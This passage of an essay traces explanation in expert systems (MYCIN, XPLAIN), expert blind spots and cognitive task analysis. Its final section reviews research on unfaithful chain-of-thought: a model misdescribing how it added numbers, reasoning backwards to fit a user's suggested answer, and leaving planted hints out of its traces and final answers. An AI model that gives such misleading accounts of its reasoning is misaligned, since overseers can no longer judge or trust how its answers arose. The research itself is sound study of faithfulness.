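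Several teaching programs followed. GUIDON-WATCH displays the taxonomy and highlights each disease as NEOMYCIN considers it. ODYSSEUS tries to work out a student's reasons from their questions. In 1986 the team was testing it on "synthetic" students, which were deliberately altered versions of NEOMYCIN.

By then Clancey had also come to see a diagnosis as an argument that has to connect every abnormal finding to a process that could have caused it. He drew this argument as a diagram, laid out much like a geometry proof. He was amazed that hundreds of expert systems named a disease without checking that it accounted for all the findings.

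An overseer, like a student, could use such a diagram. In the tuberculosis case from MYCIN's evaluation, the diagram would show the patient's week of headache with nothing connected to it, as long as someone had entered the headache as a finding. The overseer could look for unconnected findings like this one.

### XPLAIN and the digitalis dose

A physician who wants to know why a dose should go down gets little help from the strategy behind a question. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to supply the medical reason. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help physicians prescribe digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a poisonous dose is not much larger than a useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others.

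The Advisor could already translate its own code into English. If a physician typed WHY when prompted for a patient's blood calcium, the program displayed a message that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The message did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program had calculated something, some didn't understand one of its questions, and others wanted a justification. One looked at the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" He answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal, and Swartout did not count how often each kind of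 question came up.

The Advisor couldn't give such answers because it didn't need the reasons to calculate a dose. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used the reasons to write the code but hadn't included them in it. His solution was to have a program write the code and record how it did so.

XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes and effects, of the kind medical students learn in their first two years. The domain principles are general methods for getting things done, which students pick up later by watching experienced physicians. XPLAIN combines them as follows:

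1. It breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a principle for that goal. If some condition causes a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes, check the patient for the condition and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. It searches the domain model for conditions that fit. Too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, meaning the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. Low potassium and high calcium also increase automaticity, so both of them fit.
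4. It writes one check for potassium and another for calcium.
5. It works out what to do if a patient has both conditions. The model shows that neither causes the other, so two reductions would not count the same problem twice. It also shows that the effects add up, so two reductions are appropriate.
6. It runs the checks one after the other and makes each reduction a multiplication by a number below 1. Repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose.

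In one of Swartout's examples, a patient has a calcium level of 13, which is above the threshold of 11. The dose before the adjustment is 0.25 and the constant for high calcium is 0.8:

$$D_2 = C \times D_1 = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

If the patient also had low potassium, and its constant were 0.8 too, the dose would fall to 0.16.

XPLAIN keeps the whole derivation and uses it to produce explanations. If the physician types WHY when the new program requests the potassium level, the explanation is that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then types WHY for calcium, the explanation is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

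This explanation justifies the reduction, because it gives the medical reason for it. It is also faithful, because XPLAIN used that reason to write the code. XPLAIN can also describe the general principle and list the conditions it found. A student who learns the principle could apply it to other drugs and to conditions that aren't on the list.

### A mistake that the reasons exposed

The old Advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another sensitivity to digitalis and multiplied the dose by 0.67 if a patient had it. When Swartout tried to include myxedema in XPLAIN, it failed the test in step 5 because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. The program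 should therefore have accounted for myxedema when calculating how fast the patient excretes the drug.

The old Advisor's explanation of this step accurately reported that myxedema was present and that the reduction factor was 0.67, but it gave no medical claim that a reader could check. Stating the reason exposed the error. However, the developer noticed the error while building the system, and a physician reading XPLAIN's explanations might not have caught it.

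### Where XPLAIN's reasons run out

XPLAIN can explain that high calcium increases automaticity, but not how, because its domain model only links the two. It can't give a reason for the constant 0.8 either, because it prompts the developer for such values. It also can't explain tests such as those in step 5, although Swartout acknowledges that whether two effects add up is a medical question.

The program also cannot indicate how much its advice matters. Suppose that at 11 pm it recommends waiting three hours before the next dose. Following this exactly would mean waking the patient at 2 am, so a physician would want to know that a few hours make little difference with digitalis.

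Someone also has to write the domain model and the principles. Swartout first planned to write the records of the derivation by hand, because he thought a program that generated the code would be too hard to build. He found that most of the work was in representing the knowledge, and that once the representation was good enough to support explanations, generating the code took little more effort. By 1983 XPLAIN had recreated major parts of the Advisor, but not the part that calculates how the body excretes digitalis. Swartout supports his case by comparing the old and new explanations, and he reports no test of XPLAIN with physicians or students.

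He also considered working backwards from an existing program to the reasons behind it. He argued that this would require just as much medical knowledge, and that the same code might fit more than one set of reasons.

### Reconstructive explanation

An explanation doesn't have to follow the program's reasoning. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson argued that most explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained expert systems better than the people who used them. The facilities gave users little more than a trace of the program's steps. A good explanation, they argued, often has to reorganise those steps substantially and add information. They therefore treated explanation as a separate, complex problem that requires its own knowledge of the subject.

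A trace of MYCIN's alcoholism rule would list all five conditions. A separate explainer could skip the first four and explain how bacteria travel from the mouth to the lungs, and MYCIN could keep using its quick rule without being rebuilt. Researchers now try something similar with language models, using one to solve a problem and another to explain the solution.

A separate explainer may not describe the system's reasoning faithfully. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) includes fidelity to that reasoning among its requirements. The myxedema error shows why this matters. Suppose someone had added a reconstructive explainer with good medical knowledge to the old Digitalis Advisor. Asked why the dose was lower for a patient with myxedema, it could have answered that the disease slows the removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up. This is a valid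 reason for a lower dose, but the Advisor had lowered the dose because it wrongly classed myxedema as a sensitivity, and the medically correct explanation would have hidden that mistake.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer is judging. A physician deciding on one prescription may need only a sound argument for it, wherever the argument came from. But to decide whether to trust the program with the next patient, they need to know how it reaches its answers, and a reconstructed explanation could mislead them about that.

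An explainer that looks for support for a given answer may find some even when the answer is wrong, because most wrong diagnoses fit some of the facts. But if it searches good medical knowledge and finds no support, that is a useful warning.

Swartout had suggested a milder departure from fidelity, which he called "white lies". An earlier version of the Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version cut it more the lower the potassium was. He proposed keeping the earlier version as a simple first explanation, along with a record of the differences so that the user could then learn how the program really worked. XPLAIN did not do this. The idea resembles the story that bacteria eat glucose, except that the student would eventually get the correction.

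### Clancey's reappraisal in 1993

All three repairs assume that a rule has a reason and that the task is to record or recover it. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) questions this assumption. Clancey had originally thought of support knowledge as "an objective documentation for why a rule is correct", but now preferred to call a justification a design rationale. He argued that people can give any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. A useful rationale should identify what was wrong with the previous version of the rule, given how people had used it. It is therefore written after people have some experience with the rule, and it explains why the rule was revised without proving that the new version is correct.

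The tetracycline rule partly supports him. The drug does discolour growing teeth, and changing circumstances won't alter that. But one version of the rule sets the age limit at 8 and another at 7, and the explanation about teeth fits both. A physician can learn the rule's purpose from it, but not whether the age limit is right. Swartout's account of myxedema is closer to what Clancey wanted, because it identifies a fault in the old program and explains the change.

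Clancey also later saw a drawback in replacing rules with the reasons behind them. One of NEOMYCIN's metarules is to ask a general question before a specific one. This makes sense when the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. If a programmer replaced the metarule with those two conditions, the program would have to determine how rare the finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also stop asking general questions first in other situations where they might help.

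His larger regret was that the team had treated knowledge as something that experts keep in their heads and engineers pass on, "like priests" delivering commandments. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought the label should have called them the team's representations of what three physicians knew. He now wanted students to ask who had drawn up a disease taxonomy, where experts disagreed about it and when it would mislead them.

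Clancey wrote that if he could start again in 1975, he would take MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON. He would show the students what it could do, then challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why.

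## Why human experts leave out what learners need

MYCIN's rules came from physicians, and some physicians could not justify rules they followed successfully. Psychologists have since found similar gaps in what surgeons, mathematics teachers and people wiring circuits tell beginners. These gaps have at least three causes: experts can stop noticing steps they have practiced, misjudge what a beginner will find hard, or describe a task too abstractly for a beginner to act on. The cause matters because an expert who skips a step that seems obvious will supply it when asked, while an expert who is no longer aware of the step may not.

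### How practice removes steps from awareness

In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson described a process he called knowledge compilation. In his theory, people begin learning a skill with facts they can state, and practice turns those facts into if/then rules they can use without stating them.

A beginner solving 3x + 5 = 20 might know that an equation stays true if you do the same thing to both sides, that subtraction undoes addition and that division undoes multiplication. To find x, the beginner has to recall these facts one at a time and work out which applies. Subtracting 5 gives 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5.

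With practice, the facts become part of rules for particular kinds of equation, a change that Anderson called proceduralisation:

- If the goal is to find x and the equation has the form ax + b = c, subtract b from both sides.
- If the goal is to find x and the equation has the form ax = d, divide both sides by a.

The student no longer has to recall why subtraction is the right move. Since one rule always follows the other, further practice can merge them, which Anderson called composition:

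$$ax + b = c \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{c - b}{a}$$

A practised student looks at 3x + 5 = 20 and writes x = 5. In Anderson's theory, people can report what passes through working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to. The step 3x = 15 passed through working memory when the student was learning but no longer does, so a student who tries to describe every step may still leave it out.

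The merged rule is fast to use, but like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, it leaves out the reason it works. This matters for exceptions such as −3x + 5 < 20, where a student who makes the usual moves and leaves the < sign unchanged gets x < −5 instead of x > −5. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order (2 is less than 3, but −2 is greater than −3). A student who remembers that each move has to keep the statement true might notice the mistake.

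Chess players show a similar change. Adriaan de Groot, who studied them in the mid-twentieth century, concluded that experienced players see things they once had to infer. He added that nobody knew much about how this happens.

Compilation need not erase the original facts. Most mathematicians can still explain the equation, probably because they use the same principles in other work. The theory also covers only people who once knew the intermediate steps, and Clancey doubted that the people who wrote MYCIN's rules generally had. A person can pick up a rule without its reasons by copying someone else. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a book on training and human performance, warns that teaching people to link actions to conditions without any verbal explanation typically produces skills that do not transfer. The trainees don't learn the reasons for the actions or what they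 need to know to recognise the conditions that call for them.

### What experts misjudge about beginners

Experts may also leave out steps that they could easily state. In a 2003 study of trainee teachers, Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino called one version of this problem "expert blind spot."

Pupils who are new to algebra often find a story problem easier than the equivalent equation. If three tickets and a $5 programme cost $20 in all, they can find the price of a ticket by subtracting the $5 and dividing the rest by three, without writing 3x + 5 = 20. Yet in one study, trainee teachers with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve problems like this one. A teacher who starts with the notation may therefore never mention the informal reasoning that pupils could have built on. The study was about the trainees'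 beliefs, however, so it can't show how much their future pupils would lose.

Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, had people with different amounts of experience predict how long novices would need for a complex task. The experts tended to underestimate the time, and their predictions were less accurate than those of people with intermediate experience. Techniques meant to reduce this underestimate did little to help the experts, so telling experts to remember what it was like to be a beginner may not be enough.

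### When abstract instructions help

If experts misjudge beginners, someone who has just learned a task might teach it better than an expert. *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) tested this with an electronic circuit-wiring task.

The first study compared the instructions that experts and beginners gave to novices. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements, and fewer concrete ones, than the beginners did. A concrete instruction might name a wire and the terminal it goes to, while an abstract one might describe the purpose of that part of the circuit.

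In the second study, novices followed instructions from either an expert or a beginner. Those taught by a beginner performed better on the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. Hinds and colleagues then gave the novices a different task in the same domain, and those taught by an expert did better.

A test on the original task alone would have made the experts look like worse teachers. Their abstract statements were harder to use at first but seem to have helped the novices with a new circuit. Clancey's explanation of the steroids rule is similarly abstract. A student learns less about what to do for this patient from "compromised host" than from the rule, but the concept also covers patients who have never taken steroids.

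The two kinds of instructor in the experiment probably differed in more than their choice of words, so Hinds and colleagues say only that their evidence suggests the abstract concepts helped with the second task. A cleaner test would have the same instructor give concrete instructions to some novices and abstract ones to others. It could also include a group that got both, since a teacher can name the terminal and then explain what the connection is for.

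### Interviewing experts with cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for drawing out what experts leave unsaid. The interviewer usually starts with a broad outline of the task, taken from observation or a first conversation, and then goes through it in much more detail. At each point the interviewer might ask what the expert noticed, what else they considered doing, and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer then turns the answers into an ordered list of actions and decisions, which other experts can check. Clancey took a similar approach with Tim Beckett, whom he both interviewed and recorded teaching.

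*Dissecting cardiac surgery* illustrates how much such interviews can bring out. The study covers coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The researchers divided the operation into stages and used short videos to jog the memories of nine experts. They identified 137 items: 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. A textbook description of the operation could easily cover the cutting and stitching and still leave out most of these.

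### Where the 70% figure comes from

People who promote cognitive task analysis (CTA) often say that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark state this as a general fact in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, which describes a training course. Two studies of surgeons report similar figures.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, interviewed ten trauma surgeons about inserting a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of the main artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it using visual aids and surgical instruments. The last, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted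 nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Separately, the CTA interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other descriptions.

There was only one cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from the surgeon. Surgeons who had instruments in front of them also gave more complete descriptions, so surgeons could recall some of the missing steps with a little help.

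*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines how experts teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared the transcripts with a list of 46 steps, which they had drawn up with the help of cognitive task analysis interviews with three other surgeons.

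| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The figure for decisions is based on too little data to be strong confirmation. Three experts could each have mentioned five decision steps, and they left out 11 of those 15, or 73%. If one surgeon had mentioned one more step, the figure would have been 67%, and with one fewer it would have been 80%.

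The result also depends on the list. A list compiled from several surgeons can include steps that another competent surgeon does differently or considers unnecessary, and each of these would count as an omission. Because the researchers compared transcripts, they would have missed anything an expert showed by hand without mentioning it. This may partly explain why the experts described *how* to carry out only 13% of the action steps.

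These two studies are good evidence that experienced surgeons can leave out most of the decisions when they describe an emergency procedure. But they involve only a handful of surgeons and two procedures, so they are poor evidence that experts in general, including chess players and programmers, leave out 70% of decisions. The finding is still worrying for anyone who has to judge a procedure from an expert's description, because a wrong decision can make all the later steps inappropriate, however well the surgeon performs them.

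The cricothyrotomy study also hints at why experts omit steps. After the filmed sessions, the same three experts had CTA interviews. They described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer started prompting, and a total of 31 after. So they could still recall about 11 steps that they had at first either not thought of or not thought worth mentioning. They left out the other 15 even when prompted. Practice may have removed some of these from awareness, but others may be steps that these surgeons never take. Because one expert's CTA interview is also incomplete, researchers usually combine several.

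### Whether the missing steps improve training

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) produces a fuller list of steps, and people learn more from training based on it. In healthcare, such training has raised learning by an average of 45% compared with training based on older ways of analysing a task, which is a large effect for a change in course material.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the recovered steps. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that the CTA groups in earlier studies received both content from a different source and differently designed instruction. A course designer who has a precise list of decisions will probably write clearer exercises, and these can help students even when the content stays the same. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give one course designer both kinds of content and use the same kind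 of lesson and practice for each.

CTA also varies considerably between users. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, started from 1,065 studies and examined the most commonly published methods. They found that researchers did not consistently match methods to uses, so they concluded that there was no robust basis for choosing one method over another. They called CTA "more craft than technology". A hospital therefore can't use an average gain across such studies to predict the results of its own interviews.

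### Why a complete explanation can still fail

Even if an interviewer recovered every step and every reason, a first-year student who heard a teacher recite all 46 steps of the cricothyrotomy would probably remember little of them.

Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl reviewed research on this problem in 2008. They argued that explanations should fit what the learner already knows, concentrate on concepts and principles, and connect with something the learner is working on at the time. Explanations should also not replace the learner's own effort to understand the material. None of these recommendations is about making explanations more complete. GUIDON's paragraph about burns and Pseudomonas, for example, is more useful to a student who has just suggested the wrong organism for a burned patient than to one who reads it in a list of several hundred justifications.

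The kind of lesson that works best for beginners can work less well for learners who know more. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues taught students to analyse electrical circuits. Some students saw a worked example and then tried a problem, some tried the problem first, and others got examples that left them more and more steps to fill in. Overall, the three methods worked equally well. But students who knew little beforehand gained most when the example came first, while those who knew more did best with a different arrangement. An expert who teaches in a way that would suit another expert may therefore choose the wrong order as well as the wrong content.

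### What learners gain by explaining things to themselves

In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Such examples leave gaps. They may show a force resolved into two parts, for instance, but not why those two directions are convenient. The students who later solved more problems had put more effort into filling these gaps, including working out when and why a step was allowed. But better students might simply explain more to themselves, so the study could not show that explaining had helped them.

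In a 1994 follow-up experiment, Chi and another group of colleagues had fourteen eighth-grade students read a passage about the heart and blood vessels and explain each line to themselves as they went. Ten others read the passage twice, so that they also spent extra time on it. Both groups took a test before and after reading, and the students who explained the lines improved more.

All the students who produced many explanations ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, while many of the others did not. This comparison is weaker evidence because those students chose how much to explain, and the groups were small. Still, the main result suggests that people can learn by producing a justification that nobody gave them.

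This gives teachers a reason to leave some steps out on purpose. Leaving them out by accident is still a problem, because the learner needs enough knowledge to fill the gap. A student who knows how the heart's valves work can figure out why blood flows one way, but no student can infer black teeth from "less than 8 years old" without already knowing something about tetracycline. Students may also fill a gap with a plausible but false reason, so a teacher who relies on self-explanation has to check their explanations.

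### Guidance from what experts do

Most of these remedies depend on what experts can say about their own work. Another option is to have someone else examine what the experts did and describe it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, for this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

The study used real mathematics tutoring conversations with pupils in first to fifth grade. Each conversation stops just after a pupil makes a mistake and is paired with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. In one conversation, Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answers that 10 are left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert also praised it, then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

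Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, with both replies, and told it to extract the thinking process of expert mathematics teachers. It produced a guide with eight steps. The tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the pupil's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks the pupil's understanding and ends with encouragement.

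The competing guide was based on interviews with four expert tutors, which Rose Wang and colleagues had conducted for an earlier study using CTA. They had condensed the results into three steps: infer the type of error, determine a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options. For example, the error might be a guess or a careless slip, and the strategy might be to give a hint or simplify the question. So this comparison was with experts who had already had help putting their knowledge into words.

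Cho and colleagues recruited people online who had no experience of tutoring mathematics. After exclusions, 456 remained in five groups. Four of the groups received a guide and saw how two of its steps applied to three example conversations. The fifth saw the same examples with no guide and no explanation. Everyone then wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The gap between novice and expert is

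$$\text{gap} = \text{score of the expert's reply} - \text{score of the novice's reply}$$

for the same mistake, so a smaller number means that the novices came closer to the experts.

| Guide the novices received | Novices | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
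| The experts' own, from interviews | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.088 |

The guide that GPT-4o drew from the conversations, with no limit on steps, narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the experts' own guide did. Novices who used it scored slightly above the experts on average. But the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.784 to 0.607, where negative values mean the novices scored higher, so the data don't establish that the novices matched the experts.

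Most of the advantage of GPT-4o's guide was in caring, where it narrowed the gap by 0.818 points more than the experts' guide did. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.646) and must have been only about 0.2 points, because the overall score is the average of the two. Usefulness meant helping pupils to recognise and correct the mistake themselves, which is closer than caring to what most people would consider an expert teacher's special knowledge.

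The wording of the guides probably explains much of the difference. The second step in GPT-4o's guide is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anybody can do at once. In the experts' guide, encouragement is one option among eleven strategies. The guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations mentions the pupil's confidence only as something to think about, near the end of nine steps. Around 40% of replies from the group given that guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with around 60% from the group with the best guide. As in the circuit-wiring experiment, novices did better on the immediate task with a concrete instruction. Cho and colleagues did not test a different kind of task, so they could not see whether the experts' more abstract categories would have helped there.

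GPT-4o wrote its three-step guide from the same conversations, yet novices who used it did no better than those who used the experts' three steps. Access to the experts' behaviour was therefore not enough. The guide also had to turn that behaviour into instructions a novice could follow.

A separate study casts some doubt on how much of the guide was hidden expertise. The researchers had GPT-4o write the replies and gave it general tutoring tips from two university websites instead of the guide from the conversations. The overall scores did not differ significantly, though the guide did better on usefulness and the general tips did at least as well on caring. Experts' behaviour may therefore contain useful knowledge about teaching mathematics that a model can apply, but the novices did not show a clear gain from it.

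All the scores came from a model, and the main analysis used the same model that had written the guide. To check the scores, Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also had eight people with tutoring experience rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.787, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.541), so a real difference in usefulness would have been harder to detect. No pupil read any of the novices' replies, so the experiment measured how good the replies looked, not whether they taught anyone arithmetic.

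The paper's title also makes a strong claim by using the word "explain". The reason GPT-4o's guide gives for acknowledging the pupil's effort is that it helps to maintain a positive learning environment. The model was given what the teachers wrote to pupils but not their reasons, so it must have supplied this one from its general knowledge, as a reconstructive explainer would. The teachers may have had a different reason, or none that they could state.

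## Whether a language model's explanation reports how it reached its answer

MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because it printed the rules it was running, but they left out the reasons students needed. Language models can have the opposite problem. If a model advises against giving tetracycline to a young child and you ask why, it will probably write a clear paragraph about growing teeth, but those facts may have had nothing to do with its advice.

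Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, though it may not. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought (step-by-step written reasoning) also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer and draws on it when writing the answer, so the trace can influence the answer, whereas an explanation that someone requests afterwards can't. Both can still misreport how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found ways to test each.

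### How a model added 36 and 59

The most direct test compares a model's stated method with the computation inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, so the model couldn't write out any working. They then traced which internal patterns of activity, called features, had led to the answer. The model did two things in parallel and combined the results:

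1. It estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92.
2. It worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. It put these together to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one.

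Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, so it developed its own methods. Its account of carrying the 1 is therefore a reconstruction, like a textbook reason for a rule that a physician picked up through practice. A child could learn to add from this account, but the faithful one would help much less, because a child who can't yet add has no way of knowing that the sum is near 92.

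*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three other mid-sized models also use an unfamiliar method. They represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by a process that resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock face, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 hours lands on 5.

Anthropic's researchers can test some of the steps they trace inside a model by changing them. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented Texas. Replacing this with the representation of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step.

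But the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. The addition example shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often it does.

Anthropic also used the method on written reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched its internal steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but there was no evidence of that calculation inside the model. It could also work backwards from a suggested answer. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that gives 4.

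### Planting a hint

Because examining a model's internals takes so long, most researchers test faithfulness using only its inputs and outputs. They add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and look for the hint in the model's written reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggestion from a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing there.

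That was before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without it. Later in 2025, Anthropic found lower rates when it tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

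Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

1. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, including 198 in graduate-level science, and recorded its answers.
2. He asked the same questions again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option.
3. He counted the hint as an influence if the model switched to that option.
4. For those cases, he had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

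The written hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged them 7,161 times:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} = 69.7\%$$

The rate varied widely between hints.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
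| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

It also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference.

The hints in Young's study always pointed to wrong answers, so the study may overstate how often models usually acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Harmful hints are the greater danger to an overseer, but a model that copies a correct answer and presents it as the result of its own reasoning can also mislead an overseer, who may then trust the model on a question for which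 it has no hint.

Young also searched for keywords in the traces and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. Another possible explanation is that a short final answer leaves out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

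Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and argues differently each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models gave unfaithful explanations less often than other models, but still gave some.

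### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's 39%. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The scoring method alone can greatly change how faithful a model's explanations appear. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint, and 74.4% with a simple search for telltale phrases. It rose to 82.6% when a panel of three other models judged the cases the search left unclear.

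Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% of the traces as acknowledging the professor hint, while the search and panel together gave 97.3%. Most traces therefore probably mentioned the professor, but many of them presented the answer as the result of the model's own reasoning. The professor hint was one of the least acknowledged hints by Sonnet 4's stricter standard but the most acknowledged by the looser one, so it isn't safe to conclude from the table that models are especially unlikely to acknowledge social pressure.

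Both standards can matter to an overseer. Just a mention of the professor is enough to prompt the overseer to check whether the professor is right. But an overseer who wants to know how much the answer depends on the professor needs an accurate account of that influence in the trace.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava raise the more basic objection that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model does too much computation at once for a short text to report all of it. Many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models. Giving the models more computation for answering raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

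Clancey's account of the meningitis rules supports part of this objection. An explanation of the alcoholism rule would still be fair if it omitted the screening clause about age. But if a hint changed the model's answer, an explanation that leaves out the hint may mislead an overseer about where the answer came from, even if every statement in it is true.

*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how an explanation could be unfaithful without containing any invented steps. While writing a trace, a model repeatedly chooses which considerations to include and how much weight to give them. A hint can tilt each choice slightly towards one option. Suppose a question about a patient has two plausible diagnoses and a professor favours the second. The model might mention one more symptom that fits the second diagnosis and give less space to a symptom that doesn't. A reader who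 checked each sentence would find no errors, and would need independent knowledge of the patient to notice the problem with what the model had chosen to include.

### When a model needs its written reasoning

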